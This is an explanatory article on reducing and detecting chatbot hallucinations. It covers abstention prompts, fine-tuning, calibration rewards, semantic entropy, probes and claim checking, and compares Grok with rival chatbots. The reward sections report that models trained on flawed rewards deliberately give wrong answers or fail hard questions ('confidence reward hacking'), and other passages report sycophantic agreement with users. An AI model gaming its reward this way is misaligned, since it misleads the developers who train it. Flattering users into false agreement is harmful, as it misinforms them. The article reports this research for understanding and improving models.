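The prompt improved the models' choices, but tests with extreme payoffs show that GPT-5 mini wasn't calculating which choice would score more. With the original payoffs and an earlier form of the prompt, it withheld 48% of the answers it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should have made it answer only when more than 99% sure, but it still withheld just 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 increased the share withheld to 78%. The model should then have abstained every time, because a correct answer earned at most 1 point, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

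Moon's results and those of Zong and colleagues are fairly consistent. Telling a model that it may abstain, or that abstaining earns some credit, changes how often it abstains. The exact size of the penalty for an error has much less effect. Operators can therefore use a prompt to make a chatbot more cautious, but they can't assume that writing "90%" in the prompt will make its answers 90% accurate.

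### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Prompts leave the model's parameters alone. Developers can also train the model to decline, and the simplest way is to show it examples. An early method was R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions whose answers are known.
2. Sort the questions by whether the model's own answers were right.
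3. Fine-tune the model to express certainty on the questions it got right and uncertainty on those it got wrong.

Other methods use "I don't know" as the target response for questions the model can't answer. The labels identifying these questions have to come from the model being trained, because labels from a more knowledgeable model would teach it to answer questions it can't, and labels from a less knowledgeable one would teach it to decline questions it could have got right.

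Moon notes that fine-tuning has taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. In a more ambitious experiment, he tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 to adjust to the target stated in the prompt. He asked the model 2,276 TriviaQA questions and had it judge whether each of its answers was correct. He then used the known answers to convert these judgements into probabilities that the model's answers were correct. When the prompt gave a target of 50% or 90%, the training example contained an answer if the probability was above the target and an abstention otherwise. When the prompt gave no target, the example always contained an answer.

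The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at a target of 50% and none at 90%. This roughly matched the training examples, only 3.3% of which contained an answer at 90%. But at a target of 30%, which hadn't appeared in training, it answered only 17%, whereas a model following the rule would have answered at least as many questions as at 50%. At 75%, it answered 1% and did no better than a model that always abstained.

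Moon then trained another copy with four targets instead of two. It answered 64% of the questions when the target was 30%, 27% when it was 50% and 5% when it was 75%, so this copy did become more cautious as the target rose. It also scored above zero at two targets it hadn't been trained on, 40% and 60%. But it had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so it isn't clear how much the extra targets helped.

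Neither version had learned to be reliably cautious. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, both went back to answering about 93% of the questions at a target of 75%. A user could easily write such a sentence without meaning to change how careful the chatbot is.

Moon trained a control version of OLMo on labels from another model, and it chose which questions to answer about as well as the version trained on OLMo's own labels. This suggests that OLMo had learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones it could answer itself. Recognizing hard questions is still useful, because most models fail on obscure facts. The results were more encouraging for a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters. Its own labels worked better than another model's, and it scored above zero at the 75% target, which it had not been trained on, but this was a single run with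 500 questions.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reward caution directly. The earlier example had eight responses: one lucky guess, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". If each wrong answer loses a point instead of earning nothing, the average reward is −5/8. The abstention is then 5/8 above average and each wrong answer is 3/8 below it. The lucky guess still earns the highest reward, at 13/8 above average, but the seven answers taken together are below average, so training moves the model towards abstaining.

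Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can work only if it sometimes says so during training. If all eight responses are guesses, the reward has no "I don't know" to reinforce. Reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can also produce a model that always abstains, according to work by Che and colleagues that Moon cites.

A model trained with a fixed penalty is also suited to only one level of risk. One solution is to vary the penalty and state it in the prompt, but the results Moon cites are discouraging. In one set of experiments, the trained model's decisions were insensitive to the stated target. In another, by Mohamadi and colleagues, a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it, while separate models, each trained with one penalty, did well when the penalty was high. A company could offer separate models for medicine and trivia, but that is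 expensive and doesn't help if the chatbot can't tell which kind of risk a question carries.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence with every answer and reward it for stating the right number. A standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reward correctness and subtract the Brier score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe the method and compare it with several others. If the stated confidence is c, the reward is

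- 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer
- −c² for a wrong answer

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in an answer. Its reward is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if the answer is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.32. Stating 60% confidence would raise the average to 0.36, and stating 100% would lower it to 0.20.

More generally, if an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward for a given answer by stating its real chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises the reward.

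Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence can encourage it to give wrong answers deliberately. If the reward is the negative Brier score alone, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and says so averages −0.24. It could instead give an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "banana" when asked for a birthday, and state 0% confidence. Its confidence would then be perfectly accurate, and it would receive the highest possible reward, 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

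Giving the Brier score too much weight causes a similar problem. Suppose the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier score. A model that has probability p of being right, and honestly reports p as its confidence, earns an average of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The model can then score higher by deliberately failing the hard questions and answering only the easy ones. With a logarithmic score instead, the same thing happens when p is below about 65%.

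### Rewards built from confidence targets

Behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning derives similar rewards from Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. Tan and colleagues attribute the design to two 2026 papers by Wu and colleagues. The model states its answer and its confidence c without being given a confidence target. The reward combines the scores it would have received at every possible target if it had answered at targets below c and abstained at targets above c.

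One way to picture this is as a lottery. After the model replies with a stated confidence c, the trainer draws a random target t between 0 and 1. If t is higher than c, the trainer counts the reply as an abstention, worth 0 points. If t is lower, the model gets 1 point for a right answer or loses t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Overstating its confidence would make the model answer at some targets where it should abstain, and understating it would do the reverse, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly.

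If all targets are equally likely, a model with confidence c earns an average reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, those rewards are 0.8 and −0.81. At 99%, the model loses about 3.6 points for a wrong answer, because it also answers at targets where the penalty is huge.

The trainer can make some confidence targets more likely than others. Weighting each target t by 2(1 − t), which favors low targets, produces exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Tan and colleagues prove that their general family of sound rewards is the same as the family built from confidence targets, apart from a constant bonus that depends on whether the answer is right. The two methods therefore differ mostly in which targets they weight most heavily.

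### Which rewards work

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, but ran the full comparison only on Qwen 2.5 3B. The comparison used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, as well as HotpotQA, in which the model answers a question by combining information from several passages. They also made a harder version of HotpotQA by removing two passages at random, so that the model sometimes had to rely on what it had learned in training.

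| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 31% | 40% | 20% |
| Equally likely targets | 32% | 29% | 19% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Negative Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on the hardest questions in each collection, from Tan and colleagues.*

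The failures are mostly where the theory predicts. With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving right answers. With twice the Brier score, it lost more than half of its accuracy on the hardest HotpotQA questions but only about a sixth on the easiest, where accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. By the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The model was declining questions it could have answered because the reward favored doing so, though this might look like humility in an abstention test.

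A flawed reward doesn't always cause visible harm. The reward that used twice the Brier score caused none on BigMath, so a developer who tested it only there would have missed the problem.

Subtracting the ordinary Brier score lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points in these experiments and brought the model's stated confidence on BigMath close to its real accuracy. The model trained on correctness alone was the most overconfident.

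Tan and colleagues report that models trained with the theoretically sound rewards were largely as accurate as models trained on correctness alone. The exception was the reward based on equally likely targets, which lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 13 to 20 percentage points. Its very large penalties for confident errors may make training less stable, though the experiments don't establish the cause of the drop. A sound reward removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best model.

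These experiments test the incentives well, but they show little about invented birthdays. Most of the questions were mathematics problems or came with the passages needed to answer them, and all three models were small. Stating low confidence also differs from abstaining. A model trained on Damani and colleagues' reward that had no information about a person would still name a date, with a stated confidence of 0.3%. That scores slightly higher on average than "I don't know" if the grader marks abstentions as wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should decline or offer a labelled guess in such cases. Declining would be better for most users, and the chatbot's software could replace any answer below a set confidence level with "I don't know".

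### What caution costs

Any model that withholds uncertain answers will withhold some correct ones. If each withheld answer has a 40% chance of being right, about two in five would have been correct. Zong and colleagues' results give a good indication of this trade-off. They compared a plain question with their own prompt and with a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
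|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, simple instruction | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain question | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, simple instruction | 48% | 23% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain question | 31% | 66% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 22% | 23% | 55% |
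| Llama 3 8B, simple instruction | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*Shares of all PopQA questions, calculated from the published coverage and error rates and rounded.*

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini gave up about 9 right answers per 100 questions to avoid about 32 wrong ones, which is worthwhile for almost any purpose. Switching from I-CALM to the simple instruction would lose another 14 right answers and avoid another 14 wrong ones. Zong and colleagues consider the simple instruction impractical because it makes models abstain so much. It is clearly impractical for Llama, which answered only 0.2% of the questions. For GPT-5 mini, it depends on how serious an error is. If a wrong answer loses one point, the two prompts score almost the same, at about 16 points per 100 questions. If it loses three, the simple instruction scores about 3 and I-CALM about −24.

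I-CALM's advantage over simpler methods also varies by model. Zong and colleagues report that it separates right from wrong answers 28.7% better, on average, than keeping the same number of answers by choosing those with the highest stated confidence. The improvement was 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini, but GPT-5 mini did 8% worse with I-CALM. A developer with a capable model might do just as well by asking for a confidence score and discarding answers below a cutoff.

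In the Nature study, Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, declined 33% of the SimpleQA questions by default. Its accuracy rose by nine percentage points when the instructions told it always to guess. As a rough estimate, assuming it then attempted every question and its other answers stayed the same, it got about 27% of the previously declined questions right. Declining had therefore prevented nearly three errors for each correct answer it lost.

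Fine-tuning can make a model decline far more questions that it could have answered correctly. At a target of 75%, Moon's first trained version of OLMo declined about 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and should have answered based on its estimated probabilities. Much of this may be due to the training examples, which contained almost no answers at the higher of the two targets.

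Caution also transfers poorly to new subjects. The same trained model declined all 300 SimpleQA Verified questions at targets of 75% and 90%. Moon had similar trouble with software that withheld an answer if the model's recalibrated confidence was below the target. When he set up the recalibration with TriviaQA questions and applied it to PopQA at a target of 75%, the software let through too many answers and scored worse than always abstaining. When he set it up with PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still useful. The same 80% confidence may correspond to much lower accuracy on questions about obscure people than on trivia, so a developer needs test questions that resemble what users ask.

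Finally, a chatbot is harder to blame for errors if it hedges every answer. Moon also trained OLMo to state its confidence as a number, and two of the three trained versions gave 29% for nearly every answer. On average, this was closer to the model's accuracy than the confidence it stated before this training, which was almost always near 100%. But it was useless for deciding which answers to trust, like a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning. A warning under every answer that chatbots can make mistakes has the same problem. Measuring only average calibration rewards this hedging, so developers also need to check whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

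### Changes in scoring since September 2025

Some developers and benchmark owners now publish scores that penalize wrong answers. Two months after Kalai and colleagues' first paper, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, which deducts a point for each error. It later included the benchmark in its overall Intelligence Index. Developers compete for a high place on that index, so including the penalty there comes closer to what Kalai and colleagues want than a separate hallucination test would. Anthropic's net score for Claude Opus 4.6 also deducts a point for each error.

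Kalai and colleagues consider the net score better than plain accuracy but not suitable for every purpose, because it always sets the break-even point at 50%. Using a single penalty also can't show whether a model becomes more cautious when errors are penalized more heavily. To test that, evaluators would have to ask the same questions under several penalties and, as Moon recommends, check both how often the model abstains and whether its individual decisions change consistently.

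OpenAI's guidelines rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but they don't specify by how much, and Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague. Any penalty for errors makes a wrong answer worse than none, so the ranking is as compatible with a chatbot that answers when it is 1% confident as with one that waits until it is 99% confident. A developer could therefore follow the guidelines and still release a chatbot that guesses at almost everything.

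Published scores and guidelines don't show which rewards a company uses in training. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be before it answers, so even a company that trains with stated confidence targets would have to choose a default for ordinary conversations.

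## Detecting false statements after they are written

Training a model to be cautious reduces guessing but doesn't end it, so an operator may also want software that estimates whether each answer is false. Such software can compare the answer with other answers from the same model, read the model's internal activity, or look up the answer's claims.

### Semantic entropy

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, and the disagreement was itself a warning sign. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

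1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

For the second step, another language model judges whether two answers imply each other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other when the question is about the capital of France. Without this step, different wordings of the same answer would look like uncertainty.

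Suppose the ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different meanings have the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. The operator chooses a cutoff and withholds or flags any answer whose entropy exceeds it.

The grouping sometimes goes wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year alone doesn't imply the day, so the procedure put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

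Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy, which is calculated after grouping the answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy calculated without this grouping scored 0.69, as did a simple probe of the model's internal activity.

Those models are now obsolete. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested newer small models on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and reported scores of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.84 for Qwen3 4B, 0.82 for Ministral 8B and 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B. Scores also vary with the questions. For one model in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.75 on TriviaQA but only 0.51 on questions people had typed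 into Google and 0.45 on school mathematics. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark and 0.82 for the method it proposes.

Measuring how many words the sampled answers share is much simpler than semantic entropy and may work as well on short answers. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), word overlap scored 0.84 and semantic entropy 0.69 on Llama 3.2 3B, while on Qwen2.5 3B they scored 0.87 and 0.89. But Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so both differences could be due to chance.

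Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because the model has to write ten extra answers. If they all differ, the software must also compare 45 pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a version that performs as well with 41% fewer answers, which still leaves about six.

### Errors that never vary

If a model names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace ten times out of ten, the entropy of its answers is 0, the same as if it had correctly named Honolulu each time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address such errors.

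*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in four open models. The researchers sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost from the definition, since semantic entropy relies on variation between answers and the researchers selected these errors for not varying.

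In a study of Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated. But they made about as many self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, as smaller models did, or slightly more. Semantic entropy would therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's mistakes. The study didn't include the largest commercial models.

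*HACK* (2025) found that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of their errors on questions whose answers they knew, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, counted errors that rely on a strong association with the subject, such as Obama's with Chicago. They identified these errors by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its output changed. These associated errors made up 16% of all errors for Llama 3 8B and 14% for Mistral 7B. For Llama, the share rose from about 1% on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers to 29% on those with the most. This suggests that errors about popular subjects, which users probably ask about most, are more likely to look like knowledge, though a model doesn't necessarily repeat an associated error every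 time.

Consistent errors also limit how much an operator can improve a chatbot's reliability by withholding uncertain answers. If 20% of a model's zero-entropy answers are wrong, no cutoff can bring the error rate of the remaining answers below 20%. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit when they tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Entropy methods couldn't reduce its error rate to 15% unless it declined to answer almost all of them. Combining entropy with a probe lowered this minimum error rate.

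In long answers, semantic entropy may become a weaker signal after the first error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined runs of consecutive false claims by Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for the later claims in a run than for the first, and later claims outnumbered first claims by almost four to one. This fits the earlier finding that a model tends to justify its own mistakes. However, the drop makes later claims harder to detect only if it brings their entropy closer to that of true claims.

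### Probes that run while the model writes

A probe can score an answer as the model produces it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that take the activity in one of the model's last layers at each token and output the probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail. The model has already calculated this activity, so running the probe adds almost no computation.

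Most of the cost comes from labelling the training examples. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail in thousands of long answers and mark any detail it couldn't support. To test the labelling, they inserted 904 errors into passages from Wikipedia. Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

| Detector for Llama 3.3 70B | AUROC | Invented details caught |
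|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted for long answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with additions to the model's layers | 0.90 | 72% |

*Results from Obeso and colleagues on long answers. The last column uses a cutoff at which each detector wrongly flags 10% of supported details.*

The best probe also did well on medical questions, which weren't in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.91. It scored 0.88 on mathematics, even though its training targeted invented details rather than faulty reasoning. But the probes don't target false relationships between real things, such as a false claim that one real company bought another.

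Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop Llama in the middle of an answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". The remaining answers to SimpleQA questions were more often right, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for commercial use.

Other probes have failed on unfamiliar material. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied text, and tested them on a different set of questions. For Llama 2 7B, AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

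Detectors tested on RAGTruth may have learned to recognize which task an answer came from rather than the errors in it. One of RAGTruth's three tasks asks models to turn structured data into prose, and the models made far more errors on it than on the other two. A rule that labelled every answer to this task as false and every other answer as true had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for a leading detector.

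Obeso and colleagues' more encouraging results may be due to the wide range of subjects in their training data. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found that, on unfamiliar subjects, a simple measure of confidence worked better than a probe. An operator should therefore test a probe on the kinds of questions its own users ask.

Probes can also miss errors on familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues found that detectors caught Llama's unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors, which draw on the model's associations with the subject. The model's activity was much the same whether the association led to a right answer or a wrong one. Similarly, when trained to decline, the model learned to decline 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors but only 33%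 of those that had produced associated ones.

A second model can help detect errors because different models often make different mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. They gave each model's answers to a second model, scored the activity of both models, and combined the two scores. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

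*Grounding Probes* (2026) reads only the second model's activity, so an outside company could use this method on a chatbot whose internal activity it can't see. But each probe works with only one second model and is trained on labels from RAGTruth, so good results on other RAGTruth answers don't show that it would work outside that dataset.

### Looking up each claim

The claim-by-claim checkers used in benchmarks for long answers can also check answers in live use and return the evidence with each verdict. Unlike an entropy score, this shows the user what is wrong and where to look. The checkers can also catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time, because their evidence comes from outside the model.

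The main drawback is speed. According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can produce tens of claims, each requiring several searches and calls to a model. Their labelling system also works by checking details. It caught 81% of errors and wrongly flagged 16% of correct details, which gives a rough idea of the accuracy to expect. However, Wikipedia passages are probably an easy test because their subjects are well documented.

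Statements about obscure subjects are harder to check because a search may find nothing, and the checker then can't distinguish an invented fact from a true one that nobody has put online. Obeso and colleagues counted details with insufficient evidence as hallucinated. This is cautious, but it would produce many false alarms about little-known people. Müller and colleagues point out that much open-ended advice and forecasting has no suitable reference text to check against.

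The model that compares a claim with the evidence can also be wrong. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Its less confident verdicts were therefore about three times as likely to be wrong. Having a person review them would help, but would catch only 31% of the errors.

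Lookup works best where a complete list exists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they named. A program can check a package name against the official registry almost instantly. But a listed package isn't necessarily safe, because an attacker can register a name that models often invent and publish malicious code under it.

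### Asking the model to check its own answer

The check that takes the least compute is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. The probability the model gives to "True" can serve as a confidence score. In Tan, Sun and colleagues' experiments, this score had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, which is weak but better than semantic entropy's. On varying errors, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85, worse than semantic entropy's.

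A model asked to revise its answer may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its solutions to school mathematics problems without outside help. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. When the researchers used the known answers to stop it from revising correct solutions, its accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could fix some errors, but it couldn't reliably tell which solutions needed fixing.

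If a chatbot changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?", that is poor evidence that the first answer was wrong, because sycophancy can lead it to agree with a user who doubts a correct answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested how five assistants responded to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

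Checks work better when the model can't see its draft. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false justifications when Zhang and colleagues presented them in new conversations. In chain-of-verification, which *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists among possible safeguards for medical use, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test its claims, answers them separately from the draft, and then revises the draft. When Meta researchers introduced the method in 2023, it raised the share of supported facts in a Llama model's biographies from 56% to 71%.

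Outside evidence can supply facts that a model lacks. In 2023, Zhibin Gou and colleagues had ChatGPT check its answers with a search engine and then revise them, which raised its score on three sets of questions by 7.7 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the reference answers. These results come from old models. Reasoning models now often check their work before they answer, so a further review may help or harm them by a different amount.

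### What a warning is worth

The share of a detector's warnings that are correct depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 5%, or 50, are false. A detector that catches 80% of false claims will flag 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 true claims, it will raise 95 false alarms. About 30% of the flags (40 of 135) will be correct.

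The proportion depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong:

| Share of claims that are false | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

*Flags per 1,000 claims for the same detector.*

The 5% row is realistic for some uses, since it is close to the rate of invented software packages. The 1% row is close to the rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5's biographies with browsing. As chatbots improve, false alarms make up a growing share of the flags from a detector of fixed quality. For half of its flags to be correct at a 5% error rate, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 4% of true claims.

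The flags are still informative. In the 5% example, a flagged claim has a 30% chance of being false, compared with about 1% for an unflagged one. But an answer with 40 claims would have five or six flags on average, about four of them on true statements. Users who checked a few and found nothing wrong might start to ignore them. A label such as "check this" would be more accurate than "false".

The ten unflagged false claims could also do more harm than before, if users take the absence of a warning to mean the software has verified them. Müller and colleagues cite research in which people checked claims better with help from a language model, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong.

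It may be better for the software to act on a flag before the user sees the answer. A fast probe could select the 135 suspicious claims, and a slower checker could look up only those instead of all 1,000. If the checker were as accurate as Obeso and colleagues' labelling system, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 32 correct flags and 15 false alarms would remain, raising the share of correct flags from 30% to 68%. In practice, both would probably get some of the same obscure claims wrong, so the gain would be smaller.

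In September 2023, Google announced a button in its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, that compares statements in an answer with Google Search results. It highlights statements when it finds pages that support or conflict with them. The check runs only when a user asks for it, so it doesn't help people who have no reason to doubt an answer. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 describes a model with web access that checks claims in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, but the company used it to measure error rates, not to warn users. A company could also run a probe or a consistency check without showing the result, so users can't tell from a lack of warnings whether a detector is running.

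## How Grok compares with other chatbots

The statement that Grok shares the shortcomings of other generative AI combines three claims: that Grok hallucinates, that it does so about as often as its rivals, and that its errors have the same causes. xAI has conceded the first claim since it announced Grok in November 2023. The company wrote then that Grok could search for current information but, like all models trained to predict the next token, "can still generate false or contradictory information". On its help page for Grok, X also warns that the chatbot may confidently give incorrect information and advises users to verify its answers.

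It is harder to establish how often Grok hallucinates compared with its rivals. In April 2026, Grok had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, but over the next few months, two audits found more errors in its answers than in those of any other chatbot they tested.

### xAI's figures for Grok 4.1

When xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it reported that the model hallucinated much less than the earlier Grok 4 Fast. On a sample of information-seeking questions from real users, the hallucination rate fell from 12% to about 4%. On the biography questions from FActScore, the error rate fell from about 10% to 3%. Both models could search the web and answered without writing out their reasoning first.

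xAI ran these tests internally and chose the sample of user questions, and outsiders can't repeat that test without the sample. The company also compared Grok only with its own earlier model, so the figures suggest progress at xAI but don't show how Grok ranks against ChatGPT or Gemini. In the safety document for the same release, xAI reported that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken, had risen from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without it. A model can therefore become more sycophantic even as it invents fewer facts.

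### Closed-book tests

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of any model, 39%, and was one of only three that gave more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues reported that the best score on the benchmark's index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, was 4.8. Grok 4 must therefore have answered between 34% and 39% of the questions wrongly. This puts its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, between 56% and 64%. That is high, but lower than GPT-5's 81% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 88%.

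By April 2026, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on the board, 17%, and an earlier version came second with 22%. The leading version's accuracy was at most about 32%, because Grok 4.20 wasn't among the three models with the highest index, and third place was 20. If A is its accuracy, then A − 0.17(1 − A) was at most 0.20, which gives that limit.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate |
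|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39% | 34–39% | 22–27% | 56–64% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | at most 32% | 12–17% | at least 56% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

*First version of AA-Omniscience. Ranges and limits are calculated from published accuracies, rates and index positions.*

Grok 4.20 seems to have reached its low rate by declining far more questions than Grok 4 did. For every 100 questions, it gave at least 17 fewer wrong answers, but also at least 7 fewer right ones. This trade-off suits anyone who would rather have no answer than a false one. Still, at least a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, leaving aside partly correct ones.

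Less is certain about Grok 4.7, the current model. The hallucination rate circulating for it in October 2026 is 29.3%. Artificial Analysis' summary of its current leaderboard is consistent with that figure but doesn't confirm it, because it names only the three models with the lowest rates, all 14% or below. The figure also comes without an accuracy score, so it's unclear whether Grok 4.7 answers more questions correctly than Grok 4.20 or only guesses more. Artificial Analysis also changed its question set in October, so part of any rise from 17% to 29% could come from that change rather than the model.

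SimpleQA gives a more direct comparison, because Kalai and colleagues ran four large models on it under the same conditions. Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored almost the same, and their accuracy fell between Gemini 3 Pro's and Claude Opus 4.5's.

### Health questions

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The models were obsolete by the time BMJ Open published the study in April 2026. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as Grok 2, ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3.

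Two experts in each subject rated 250 chatbot answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm. Half of the answers were problematic. Grok had the highest share at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%, according to LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*.

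Accounts of the study differ on what the 58% means. In the journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, it is the share of Grok's answers that were highly problematic (29 out of 50). In the LBC and ScienceAlert reports, it is the share that were problematic to any degree.

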